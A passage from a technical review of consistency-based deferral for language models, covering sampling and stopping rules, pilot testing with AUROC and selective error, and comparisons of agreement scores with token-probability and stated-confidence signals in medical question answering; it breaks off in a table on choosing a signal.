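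Software can draw samples one at a time and stop when the result looks clear. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) lists rules that stop once enough answers agree, and others that give more samples to questions that look difficult. Most of these rules are designed to find the model's most common answer with few samples. Deferral, however, requires catching rare dissenting answers, because one may be the only warning. If the software stops after three matching answers, it has a 73% chance of missing an answer that the model gives 10% of the time. Waiting for five matching answers lowers that chance to 59%.

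If the rule is to defer on any disagreement, sampling can safely stop at the first one, because further samples cannot change the decision. In the data from Arana and colleagues, 81% of cases would still need all five samples, so stopping early would save at most 11% of the queries. Drawing samples in sequence also takes longer, because each run has to finish before the next begins (*Funnel of Thoughts*, 2026).

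A formal guarantee requires far more samples. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) derives a rule that certifies the most common answer and finds that the rule never triggers within 20 samples. By its formula, even a model that gave the same answer every time would need 53 samples for 95% confidence. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that if a vendor runs the stopping rule and charges for each answer, a dishonest one could generate extra answers and make each look necessary, so deployers are better off running the rule in their own software.

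Stopping a single chain of reasoning early is much riskier. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) checked a model's current answer at intervals while it was working. A rule that stopped the model after three confident, matching answers was right 50.5% of the time, but the model got 90.7% of the same problems right when it finished. Agreement over the last five checks did not identify more reliable answers, with 90.4% correct. Only agreement throughout the run did, with 97.8% correct, but that happened in just 186 of 1,500 runs.

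### A starting design and its cost

For multiple-choice questions, the mix in the sotorasib example is a reasonable place to start:

| Runs | Wording | Option order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Original | Original |
| 3 | Original | Three other orders, including the reverse |
| 3 | Three checked rewordings | Original |

Every run is a new session at the vendor's default temperature, so the model reasons afresh each time. The two identical runs show how much the model varies when the input doesn't change. The software scores the first run's answer by the share of all eight runs that match it. Initially, it releases that answer only if all eight runs agree, and otherwise defers. For open-ended questions, more rewordings can replace the reorderings, and the software has to group the answers by meaning.

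Generating the rewordings takes one more query, for a total of nine per case, not counting the small classifier that checks them. A clinic with 1,000 cases a day would send 9,000 queries. If its software asks the model the same question about every patient and only the record changes, staff can check three rewordings once and reuse them, which lowers the total to 8,000. The clinic could save a little more by running four variants first and the other four only if those agree. If the first four disagree in 20% of cases, the average is 7.2 queries per case, or 7,200 a day.

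Before launch, the clinic needs a pilot on labelled cases to choose the number of runs and set the threshold. Running the eight variants and 12 further repeats on 300 cases takes 6,000 runs. It can then draw smaller sets from these answers, as Del and colleagues did, and see how many errors three, five or eight runs would have caught. If five runs catch nearly as many errors as eight, using five would save 3,000 queries a day.

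## Testing the score against real errors in medicine and other high-stakes work

A clinic's pilot has to show whether the answers a model changes are wrong more often than the ones it keeps. A sound test has six steps:

1. Collect cases from the task itself, with correct answers that somebody settled without seeing the model's.
2. Before looking at any results, write down the perturbations, the number of runs, the score and the levels of coverage.
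3. Run the variants on the system that will go live.
4. Compute the AUROC and an interval around it.
5. Compute the selective error at each level of coverage.
6. Compare the selective error with what the clinic would get by deferring the same number of cases at random.

### Choosing the cases and fixing the rules

Exam questions are a poor substitute for a clinic's own cases. Wang and colleagues found that unanimous answers were wrong 13.4% of the time on MedQA but 79.0% of the time on a set of expert-level medical questions. A clinic that trusted unanimity because of the MedQA result could release mostly wrong answers on harder cases.

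Exam options also contain clues that a model wouldn't have with a real patient. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) showed three strong models only the four options, without the questions. The models still chose the right option about 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Setting the rules in advance guards against lucky results. Suppose a team tries ten useless scores on the same cases, and each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than guessing. If the scores are independent, there is a 22% chance that at least one will pass.

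The third step matters because software and hardware can change a model's answers. In *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models*, D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues (2026) ran four models at temperature zero on two computers with different graphics cards and versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on those cards. Only 45% to 75% of the answers matched, depending on the model, although accuracy barely changed.

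*A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications* first repeated questions with chatbot memory switched on, which made the answers artificially consistent across sessions.

### How many cases the test needs

To get a confidence interval for the AUROC, software can draw cases at random from the pilot, allowing repeats, and recompute the AUROC. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) does this 10,000 times and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. It draws right and wrong answers separately, so every redraw contains the same number of errors.

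The number of errors largely determines the width of the interval. These figures come from a standard approximation, for a model that gets 13% of cases wrong and a score with an AUROC of 0.70:

| Cases in the pilot | Errors | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 0.53 to 0.87 |
| 300 | 39 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 130 | 0.65 to 0.75 |

With 100 pilot cases, the clinic can barely distinguish a useful score from guessing, and with 300 it can tell that the score works but not how well.

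Agreement scores take so few values that selective error can't always be measured at a chosen coverage without breaking ties. With three votes, a case can only be unanimous, split two to one or split three ways. If 70% of cases are unanimous, reaching 80% coverage means releasing some two-to-one splits and deferring others with the same score. Evaluators can average the error over random choices among the tied cases, but they should also report the error at 70% coverage, which the clinic can reach without choosing at random.

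Two scores are only comparable at the same coverage, because otherwise one may look better just because it defers more cases. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares systems at the same coverage.

### Comparing with random deferral

Deferring cases at random leaves the error rate unchanged on average, but in a small pilot it can appear to lower it by luck. If a model gets 160 of 200 cases right, its accuracy on a random half of the 200 will be at least 85% about 6% of the time.

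In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen Van, Kieu Thi Thu and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model play different medical specialists. Each copy analysed a question alone and voted, then read a summary of all three analyses and voted again. A final call to the model chose the answer. The team measured agreement before and after the consultation and used each measurement to predict errors in the final answer. A vote the software could not read counted as a dissent.

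Qwen3-32B's final answers on MedQA were wrong 16.7% of the time, which is also the expected error under random deferral. At 80% coverage, ranking the answers by agreement after the consultation reduced the error only to 15.5%, while ranking them by agreement before the consultation reduced it to 10.2%.

The same thing happened with all three models, on both MedQA and a set of Vietnamese medical questions. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.69 before the consultation and 0.54 to 0.57 after it. When one specialist had the right answer and the other two shared a wrong one, that specialist switched to the wrong answer in 59% to 72% of cases. On MedQA, when all three specialists agreed after the consultation, the answer was right 81% to 94% of the time if they had also agreed before it, but 58% to 63% of the time if they had been split two to one.

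The consultation did not improve the answers either. With nine model calls per question, Qwen3-32B was right 83.3% of the time on MedQA, compared with 86.3% for a majority vote over five independent samples. Developers who use several cooperating agents should therefore record each agent's answer before the agents read one another's work, and use those answers to decide when to defer.

### The largest medical test

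In *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) preregistered a study of seven open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers without sending patient records elsewhere. To test deferral, they asked each unchanged question ten times and used the entropy of the answers as the warning score.

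The reported results cover four tasks. LongHealth contains questions about long, fictional patient records, and BioASQ contains questions from biomedical experts. PubMedQA questions are about what a research abstract shows. In the fourth task, the model uses real emergency department records to predict where each patient went next, such as home or a hospital ward.

| Task | Answers scored | AUROC (95% interval) | Accuracy gain from deferring half |
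|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth | 1,559 | 0.73 (0.70 to 0.75) | 10.2 points |
| BioASQ | 1,040 | 0.69 (0.65 to 0.72) | 10.3 points |
| PubMedQA | 1,990 | 0.58 (0.56 to 0.60) | 4.9 points |
| Emergency department | 1,930 | 0.56 (0.53 to 0.58) | 4.3 points |

All four gains were larger than those from random deferral. Releasing the more consistent half of the answers instead of a random half would avoid about 102 errors per 1,000 released answers on LongHealth and 43 in the emergency department.

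If the model is 4.3 points more accurate than average on the released half of the emergency cases, it is 4.3 points less accurate on the deferred half, a gap of only 8.6 points. A doctor reviewing the deferred cases would therefore find only slightly more errors than in the released ones. On LongHealth, the gap would be about 20 points, which staff would notice more easily.

The gains depend on the error rate as well as the AUROC. A model that is wrong 10% of the time can't gain more than 10 points from any score. This may explain why BioASQ had a lower AUROC than LongHealth but about the same gain.

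The intervals may be slightly too narrow. LongHealth has only 400 questions, so the 1,559 answers probably come from several models, and models often get the same questions wrong. Resampling whole questions, each with all its answers, would account for this.

Eryılmaz and colleagues attribute the spread in AUROC to how often the model repeated its answers. On LongHealth, its self-agreement was 0.94 when it was right and 0.77 when it was wrong. In the emergency data, the figures were 0.83 and 0.79, so wrong answers were almost as consistent as right ones. A model may guess differently each time when it misses a detail in a long record, but apply the same mistaken rule on every run when it misjudges which patients need a hospital bed.

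The emergency labels may also weaken the result. They record where each patient went, which can depend on free beds or a doctor's caution as well as medical need, so some answers that count as wrong may have been reasonable.

The study also tested whether better prompting could prevent the errors, comparing 12 techniques that ranged from direct answers to several rounds of checking. Of 176 comparisons with the baseline, 52 showed a significant improvement and 54 a significant decline. Taking a majority vote over ten samples raised accuracy by only 0.15 points. As with Laya and reordered options, disagreement among answers was far more useful for deciding when to defer than for choosing a better answer.

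On free-text answers, a simpler rule-based method did almost as well as grouping by entailment (AUROC 0.686 versus 0.692). A hospital could start with the rule-based method, at least for answers like these.

### The same consistency can mean different things

Xu, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, asked four systems the same 237 multiple-choice questions twice. The first prompt asked only for an answer. The second asked the model to explain why each option was right or wrong before choosing. The two runs therefore differed in both random sampling and instructions, and the second prompt may have changed how well the models reasoned.

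The table shows what would happen if a deployer released the second answer whenever it matched the first and deferred the rest. The last two rows were calculated from the published counts.

| | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.0 Pro | GPT-4o | Sider Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer twice | 206 (87%) | 202 (85%) | 166 (70%) | 169 (71%) |
| Right among these | 192 (93%) | 187 (93%) | 142 (86%) | 126 (75%) |
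| Errors deferred | 21 of 35 (60%) | 17 of 32 (53%) | 47 of 71 (66%) | 43 of 86 (50%) |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

GPT-4o and Sider Fusion repeated their answers about equally often, but the repeated answers were wrong 14% of the time for GPT-4o and 25% for Sider Fusion. A hospital that replaced GPT-4o with Sider Fusion and kept the same deferral rule would release many more errors at about the same coverage. Sider Fusion passes questions to different companies' models, so some of its answers may have changed because the model did.

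The team tested these old systems in March 2025, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how current models perform. The sample is also small. Of the 206 answers DeepSeek V3 repeated, 14 were wrong, an error rate of 6.8% with a 95% interval of about 4% to 11%.

Xu and colleagues also told each model that its answer was incorrect and asked it to try again. Wrong answers changed more easily than right ones, a question that Nikeghbal and colleagues left open. Depending on the model, 51% to 60% of wrong answers changed after the first challenge, compared with 24% to 28% of right ones.

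As a deferral signal, challenging the model gives an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.66, lower than the two-prompt check for every model. It would also send about a third of the questions to staff. Challenging the model therefore helps somewhat in detecting errors, but asking the question again in a new session worked better here.

### When consistency adds little or nothing

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked models each question ten times and called a model "sure" if at least nine answers matched. The last two columns below show accuracy on the "sure" questions and average accuracy, which is also the accuracy we would expect on the remaining questions if the model deferred at random. All results are for five-option MedQA questions.

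| Model | Temperature | Questions where "sure" | Right when "sure" | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedLlama3 | 0.3 | 96% | 75% | 74% |
| Bio-Medical Llama 3 8B | 0.7 | 60% | 79% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.7 | 70% | 59% | 56% |
| BioMistral 7B | 0.7 | 34% | 20% | 33% |

The second model gained nine points by deferring on 40% of questions. MedLlama3 gained almost nothing because its answers were nearly always consistent. BioMistral's consistent answers were less accurate than its average, so deferring its inconsistent answers would have been worse than deferring at random. Its 20% accuracy is what random guessing among five options would give. It may have favoured a particular letter on questions it couldn't answer, and reordering the options would show whether it did.

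Larger models were more consistent, including when they were wrong. On general knowledge questions at a temperature of 0.3, Llama 3.3 70B got about 19% wrong, and its answers were consistent on nearly all of those. Raising the temperature made errors easier to detect in another large model, Qwen 2.5 72B. Its answers were inconsistent on about 2 of every 17 errors at 0.3 and 7 of 17 at 1.0, while the share of all questions with consistent answers fell only from 96% to 87%. Higher temperatures gave no steady benefit on MedQA, so the pilot should test the setting on the clinic's own task.

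### Right every time, or just the same every time

ReMedQA has two measures that separate consistency from correctness. *ReCon* is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer to all seven versions, right or wrong. *ReAcc* is the share on which it gives the right answer to all seven. The benchmark's questions come from MedQA, Indian medical entrance exams and the medical parts of a general knowledge test.

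Dividing ReAcc by ReCon gives a rough estimate of how often a consistent answer is right. The estimate is rough because a free-text answer that matches none of the options counts as inconsistent but can still count as correct.

| Model | Average accuracy | Same on all seven (ReCon) | Right on all seven (ReAcc) | Right among consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 62.8% | 58.0% | About 92% |
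| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 39.8% | 35.8% | About 90% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.1% | 17.3% | 8.9% | About 51% |
| MedGemma 4B | 52.1% | 6.2% | 3.3% | About 53% |

Consistency across the versions goes with much higher accuracy for GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, but not for the two small models. Medical training didn't make models more consistent, which matches the comparisons by Alkaeed and colleagues.

However, a deployer cannot use ReCon as a deferral score, because two of the seven versions require the answer key. One always moves the correct option to position D, and the other replaces that option with "None of the provided options". Nobody can make these changes for a new patient whose diagnosis is unknown.

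The second change also affects right and wrong answers differently because it removes the correct option. A model can repeat a wrong answer, but if it first chose the correct option, it has to detect that the option is missing. This makes right answers look less consistent, especially in small models, and may be why Llama 3 8B's consistent answers were less accurate than its answers on average.

A third version asks the model to pick all the incorrect options, which is a different task. Only the remaining changes would suit a deferral check: removing the option letters, replacing them with Roman numerals, and asking the question without options. Cocchieri and colleagues found that when a model changed its answer in only one version, the cause was usually the missing correct option, the request for incorrect options or the open-ended question. ReCon therefore probably understates how often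 the models' answers would agree under harmless perturbations alone.

### Two studies that found no link

D'Amario and colleagues conclude that high consistency does not indicate correctness. They tested small models on 91 questions for specialists in paediatric endocrinology, which covers diabetes, growth and hormone disorders in children. The models answered only about a third correctly, compared with the fifth expected from guessing among the five options.

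They ran four models ten times per question. These are the results for the two models with the most questions on which all ten answers matched:

| Model | Temperature | All ten answers matched | Right among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 0.3 | 25 questions | 14 (56%) |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 1.0 | 14 questions | 10 (71%) |
| Diabetica-7B | 0.3 | 29 questions | 13 (45%) |
| Diabetica-7B | 1.0 | 10 questions | 3 (30%) |

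At temperature zero, HuatuoGPT-o1 answered 35% of the questions correctly and Diabetica-7B answered 30% correctly. HuatuoGPT-o1's fully consistent answers were right more often than its answers overall, as were Diabetica-7B's at the lower temperature. The samples are too small to tell by how much: HuatuoGPT-o1 had 14 right out of 25 fully consistent answers, which gives a 95% interval of about 37% to 73%.

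The conclusion holds if it means that a clinician should not trust an answer just because the model repeats it, since 11 of those 25 answers were wrong. The data do not support the stronger claim that consistency is unrelated to correctness.

Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* of language models, also looked for a link and mostly found none. They gave 518 diagnostic exam questions to GPT-4 without answer options and ran each one 100 times with each of five prompts. One score used embeddings of the whole text to measure how similar the replies were in meaning. The other used the entropy of the model's choices at each token.

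With four of the five prompts, the scores did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect diagnoses. With the fifth, which asked the model to reason from associations between symptoms, signs and lab results, the token-based score was higher for correct diagnoses.

These results are weak evidence against a deferral check, because neither score compares the final diagnoses. The correctness labels also came from an earlier study, in which doctors reviewed different GPT-4 replies, so a case could count as correct even if GPT-4 got it wrong in many of the 100 new runs.

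### Flip rates without a link to errors

Medical journals often publish consistency figures, but these alone can't show when a model should defer. In *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions*, five models answered each question five times, and each model's five answers matched on 94.6% to 98.0% of questions. Three of the models still got only about half the questions on clinical examination right. A rule that defers on any disagreement could flag at most 5.4% of all the questions, and the consistency rates don't show whether those were the questions the models got wrong.

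*Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* has similar figures for more recent models on the inherited blood disorder thalassemia. The models gave the same answer across sessions 92.7% to 94.5% of the time on single-choice questions and 72.1% to 84.2% of the time on a separate group of multiple-choice questions. Question format can therefore affect how stable a model looks, and again these rates do not show which answers were wrong.

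Del and colleagues also found a link between disagreement and errors on individual questions outside medicine. Compared with health, the link was stronger in engineering and weaker in law. These were test questions with known answers, so a law firm that wants a model to review contracts would still have to run the test on contracts its lawyers have already reviewed.

Huang and colleagues measured flip rates on bank customers' messages, but a bank cannot tell from those rates how many messages would reach the wrong department.

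*A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications* is meant to help engineers, but its test questions are about sport. The paper tested four models on the total playing time in a season for each of eight sports leagues, asking each question five times. The average accuracy of each group of five answers closely followed the group's stability, with an R² of 0.94 across 64 groups.

Accuracy and stability are related partly because of how they are calculated. Suppose the correct answer is 100 hours and a model answers 100 four times and 70 once. The one wrong answer lowers the average accuracy to 94% and the stability score to about 86%. Any occasional large error will lower both figures. The five groups that fitted the trend worst all came from leagues with little online coverage, and in four of them the answers were more consistent than accurate.

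An organisation that has only flip rates can check them against real errors without labelling every case. Suppose a bank has run eight variants of each of 1,000 messages, and the answers disagree on 100 of them. Staff could label all 100 unstable cases and a random 200 of the 900 stable ones. If 30 of the unstable answers and 10 of the labelled stable ones are wrong, the stable group has an error rate of about 5%, or 45 errors in 900. The check would then catch about 30 of 75 errors, an estimate that requires 300 labels instead of 1,000.

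## Instability compared with the model's own confidence

Running a model eight times per case is worthwhile only if disagreement among its answers reveals errors that signals from one or two runs would miss. Three such signals are the probabilities of the model's answer tokens, a confidence level included in its reply, and the probability it assigns to the statement "my answer is true".

### Three kinds of confidence

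Token probabilities are easiest to use when the answer is a single letter. The software ends the prompt with "Final answer:" and reads the probability of each option letter as the next token. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) follows this protocol, which gives the whole distribution in a single run, without sampling noise. Some of the probability may go to tokens that aren't option letters, such as "The". If B has 60% and the other letters have 20% between them, B's share among the letters is 0.60/0.80, or 75%. This method requires the vendor to expose the probabilities.

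A model's confidence is harder to measure for free-text answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so long answers get very low probabilities. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, add that a model can give very different probabilities to two answers with the same meaning.

Software can get a model's stated confidence through any text interface, using only a few extra tokens, by asking the model to end its reply with a number from 0 to 100. The number is often far too high. When Wang and Zhang asked the small model Qwen3-4B questions that require combining several facts, it was right 26% of the time, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 64 points. Asking it to divide 100% among several candidate answers and "none of the above" cut the gap to 20 points. Software can also convert phrases such as "I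 am not very sure" into numbers, but this worked less well than asking for a number.

If token probabilities are available, the software can use them to calculate the model's confidence instead of relying only on the number it writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model write its confidence as a decimal and reads the probability of each possible first decimal digit. Each digit stands for the middle of its range, so 9 counts as 0.95. The confidence is the average of these values, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the model would write 9 with a probability of 70%, 7 with 20% and 5 with 10%, its confidence is 0.87.

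The self-check, P(True), uses a second short query to ask the model whether its answer is correct. If the software can't read the model's probabilities, it can ask the model to reply "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure" and score these replies as 1, 0 and 0.5.

### Recalibrating a score on labelled cases

Labelled cases can correct overconfidence in all three signals. The usual method, temperature scaling, applies the formula for sampling temperature to the finished confidence score. For a single confidence *p*, it changes the odds:

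new odds = (p / (1 − p))^(1/T)

Suppose a pilot contains 200 answers at 95% confidence, of which 160 are right. Confidence of 95% is odds of 19 to 1, while the observed accuracy of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Setting T to ln 19 / ln 4, or 2.12, turns 95% into 80%. The same T lowers 99% to 90% and 70% to 60%. Answers in a real pilot have many different confidence levels, so the software picks the T that makes the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable.

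A stated confidence of 100% has infinite odds, so the software has to cap it before scaling, for example at 99%. Temperature scaling can't move a confidence from above 50% to below it. When a model is usually wrong but states high confidence, two other methods can lower the confidence below 50%. Platt scaling adds a constant shift to the formula, and isotonic regression fits a flexible curve that never falls as stated confidence rises.

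These corrections often fail to carry over to new tasks. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted an isotonic curve to the stated confidence of Qwen3-14B on trivia questions, which reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 17.8 points to 1.3. On three other sets of factual questions, the same curve reduced the gap from 54.2 points to only 27.4.

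Recalibration barely affected the AUROC in either setting, because it changes the scores but not the order of the cases. A clinic can therefore defer the least certain fifth of its cases without recalibration, but it needs recalibration to read a score of 90% as a 10% risk of error.

The agreement share also needs correction, but a table is simpler than a formula here. The clinic can record how often the pilot's answers were right at each level of agreement. On MedQA, for example, Wang and colleagues found that unanimous answers were right 86.6% of the time.

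### When repeated answers add information

In the earlier example, a model answers with a single letter, without reasoning, and gives B a probability of 90% and C 10%. If software can read these probabilities directly, resampling at a temperature of 1 only produces a noisy estimate of them. Five repeats sometimes all agree and sometimes split 4-1, so the same case gets a different agreement share depending on luck.

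*Mind the Generation Process* (2025) excludes self-consistency from its comparison of confidence methods, partly because answers can agree and still be wrong. The same objection applies to the token probability of a one-token answer.

Reasoning changes the relation. The probability that a model ends with answer *a* is then a sum over every chain of reasoning *r* it might write:

P(a) = Σ P(r) × P(a | r)

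*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out that the probability of the first token doesn't measure the answer the model eventually gives. Reading the answer letter's probability after the reasoning gives P(a | r) for only one chain, and this may be close to 100% because the reasoning already leads to one answer. If seven of ten chains end in azithromycin and three in penicillin V, each run may show 99% for its own answer, and the split is visible only across repeated runs.

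Xi and colleagues' results fit this account. On trivia questions, the average probability of the answer tokens after reasoning had an AUROC of 0.636, compared with 0.825 for the same model's stated confidence.

Even without reasoning, rewording and reordering can add information because token probabilities describe only the prompt that the model received. A deployer with access to these probabilities can average them for each option across four option orders, which captures the effect of order without sampling noise. The gain is limited because low confidence and instability often occur on the same cases. Laya's answers, for example, flipped most in its least confident third of cases.

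### A benchmark of 24 methods

Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only a model's text output. They tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini on 500 questions from each of four datasets. Three datasets had open questions, and the fourth, TruthfulQA, was multiple-choice. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Method | Open questions | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one run | 0.698 to 0.771 | 0.746 to 0.800 |
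| Stated confidence, averaged over five runs | 0.790 to 0.825 | 0.782 to 0.848 |
| Agreement over five runs of one wording | 0.761 to 0.783 | 0.692 |
| *SPUQ* (original and four paraphrases) | 0.776 | Not tested |
| Hybrids | 0.776 to 0.826 | 0.765 and 0.856 |

If a deployer is already running the model five times, asking for a confidence number in each run seems well worth doing. On open questions, the weakest of the averaged confidence methods beat the best of nine agreement scores. Asking did not visibly reduce accuracy, which averaged 69.7% with a simple request for confidence and 69.6% without one.

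The multiple-choice result for agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from testing one score, semantic entropy, on one dataset, TruthfulQA, without reordering the options. TruthfulQA also targets common misconceptions, which a model may repeat every time.

Hybrids combine signals in different ways:

- **BSDetector** averages agreement with a text version of the self-check, giving agreement a weight of 0.7.
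- **DiNCo** reduces the confidence in an answer if the model is also confident in its rivals. A model that gives 90% to each of two incompatible answers ends up at 50%. The method then averages this figure with agreement.
- **SteerConf** asks the question under prompts that urge more or less caution. It multiplies the average confidence by a measure of how steady that confidence is and by the agreement share.
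- **UF** replaces the chosen option with "all other options are wrong" and tests whether the model returns to its original choice. It combines the result with the entropy of repeated answers.

SteerConf had the highest average on open questions, at 0.826, but only 0.765 on multiple-choice ones, where asking for two candidate answers with confidence levels in a single run scored 0.800. UF reached 0.856, about the same as T3, a method that makes the model argue for every option before rating them. But T3 lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy to 66%, from around 80% with most other methods.

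Wang and Zhang conclude that no method is best in every case and that hybrids do well under most conditions. BSDetector is an exception among the hybrids, with an average no better than *SPUQ*'s. A method can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. Under SteerConf, GPT-5-mini answered 96% of one dataset's questions correctly, but its confidence was off by an average of 44 points, probably because the model reacted too strongly to the prompts urging caution. With so few errors in 500 questions, the AUROCs for that model and dataset are imprecise, so the averages are a better guide than the top result for any one model and dataset.

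### Results on clinical questions

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested ten open models on 1,810 clinical questions from 11 specialties. They compared token probabilities, semantic entropy over ten samples, and elicited confidence, for which the model rereads the question and its answer and then rates its certainty. Semantic entropy gave the best results overall and worked well for most of the small models. Larger models tended to give more reliable confidence ratings.

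The software shuffled the options before every sample, so the score measures the effect of reordering as well as resampling. The models also wrote long answers, so the token scores covered the wording of a whole reply instead of the probability of one letter. The study therefore supports variants over token probabilities for long answers, but it does not test one-letter answers.

For two reasoning models, Testoni and Calixto also tried an alternative that needs little compute. They counted the tokens, questions and uses of "Wait" in the reasoning, then trained a simple regression on 40% of the labelled questions to predict errors from these counts. The table shows results for the six more common specialties. The calibration gap is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

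| Signal | Runs | AUROC, DeepSeek-R1-70B | Calibration gap | AUROC, s1.1-32B | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 1 | 0.661 | 16.8 | 0.735 | 15.9 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 1 | 0.686 | 9.7 | 0.773 | 12.8 |
| Counts from the reasoning | 1 | 0.793 | 1.4 | 0.769 | 3.9 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.837 | 5.1 | 0.861 | 6.5 |

The counts have the smallest calibration gap because the team fitted the regression using the correct answers but left the other scores uncorrected. A fair comparison of calibration would recalibrate all four scores on the same labelled questions. On the less common specialties, the counts helped DeepSeek-R1 but did little for s1.1.

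Semantic entropy detected errors much better in some specialties than in others. For GPT-4.1, its AUROC was about 0.90 in cardiology, 0.71 in clinical laboratory science and 0.50 in speech-language pathology, where the model answered only 31% of the questions correctly. Some of this variation is due to chance, since GPT-4.1 made only about 15 errors on the cardiology questions. But a hospital can't assume a score that works in one department will work in another.

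The study also used conformal prediction to produce sets of answers that should contain the correct one 90% of the time. The sets contained the correct answer 85.5% of the time for Llama 3.1 70B, 93.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 90.1% for a medical version of Llama. Llama 3.1 70B, the only model to miss the target, also gave the smallest sets, averaging 1.08 options.

### Confidence is unstable too

Harmless perturbations can change a model's confidence score as well as its answer. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) used several methods to sort questions into those a model knows and those it doesn't, then shuffled the answer options and sorted the questions again. These results are for Mistral 7B on MMLU, a general knowledge test, with overlap measured as the Jaccard index of the two lists.

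| Signal | Same verdict in both orders | Overlap, "knows" | Overlap, "does not know" | Combined overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 75% | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Stated confidence | 76% | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Self-check | 63% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Zhao and colleagues summarise the token probability result as around 40% agreement. That figure is the combined overlap, a kind of average that stays low if either list changes a lot. The verdict stayed the same on 75% of questions. For deferral, the "does not know" column matters most. Its overlap is 0.28, so two lists of 100 deferred cases would share only about 44.

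Of the questions classed as known in both orders based on token probability, Mistral gave the same answer both times for only 66%. A confidence threshold would have released all of these answers, while a reordering check would have caught the ones that changed.

Steadier confidence isn't necessarily better at identifying errors. Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B 1,502 multiple-choice questions in four option orders. After allowing for sampling noise, they found that the model's stated confidence had a standard deviation of only 1.8 points across orders, because it was near 90% for almost every answer. When they trained a version to state better-calibrated confidence, the standard deviation rose to 3.6 points, but AUROC also rose, from 0.729 to 0.854. Deployers should therefore judge a confidence score by how well it identifies errors, and average it over a few variants if it differs between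 them.

### Combining confidence and agreement

With only two runs, answers either match or differ, so agreement cannot rank the cases within either group, but stated confidence can. Del and colleagues averaged agreement and stated confidence with equal weight, using the confidence from the runs that gave the most common answer. If two runs agree, with stated confidence of 70% and 80%, the combined score is (1 + 0.75)/2, or 0.875.

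| AUROC by subject | Stated, one run | Stated, eight runs | Agreement, eight runs | Combined, two runs | Combined, eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Engineering | 0.792 | 0.830 | 0.835 | 0.865 | 0.873 |
| Health | 0.699 | 0.743 | 0.718 | 0.762 | 0.779 |
| Law | 0.574 | 0.594 | 0.668 | 0.654 | 0.681 |

On health questions, one run with a stated confidence was about as informative as five runs scored by agreement, which had an AUROC of 0.695. Combining both signals over two runs beat either signal alone over eight. Law was an exception, as stated confidence was barely better than guessing and eight runs scored by agreement beat two scored by both signals. The best weights for combining the signals may differ for other models.

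CoCoA combines token probabilities with agreement by multiplying two measures of uncertainty:

uncertainty = −ln(probability of the answer) × average dissimilarity to the samples

Suppose the released answer has a probability of 0.60 and matches four of five samples. The first factor is 0.51 and the second is 0.20, so the score is their product, 0.10. If the answer's probability were 0.90, the score would be 0.02. An answer gets a high score only if it is both improbable and unlike the other samples.

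Vashurin and colleagues tested CoCoA on question answering, translation and summarization with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They rated each method on a scale from 0, for deferring at random, to 1, for deferring in the ideal order. On question answering with Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored 0.397, average token probability 0.532, and CoCoA using average token probability 0.571. CoCoA improved on average token probability alone in eight of nine combinations of model and task. Token probabilities did much better here than in the clinical benchmark, perhaps because these were base models, which had not been trained as assistants.

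Multiplying dissimilarity by the uncertainty from token probabilities causes a problem for multiple-choice questions. Because two option letters either match or don't, every unanimous case has a dissimilarity of zero, so its total uncertainty is zero however low the token probability. Vashurin and colleagues found that multiplying worked better than adding, but they measured similarity on a continuous scale. For option letters, an average like the one Del and colleagues used still distinguishes unanimous cases by their token probabilities.

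### Choosing a signal

The best starting point depends mainly on what the vendor exposes and how the model answers.

| Situation | Signal to try first |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities, one-letter answers, no reasoning | Letter probabilities, averaged over a few option orders or wordings |
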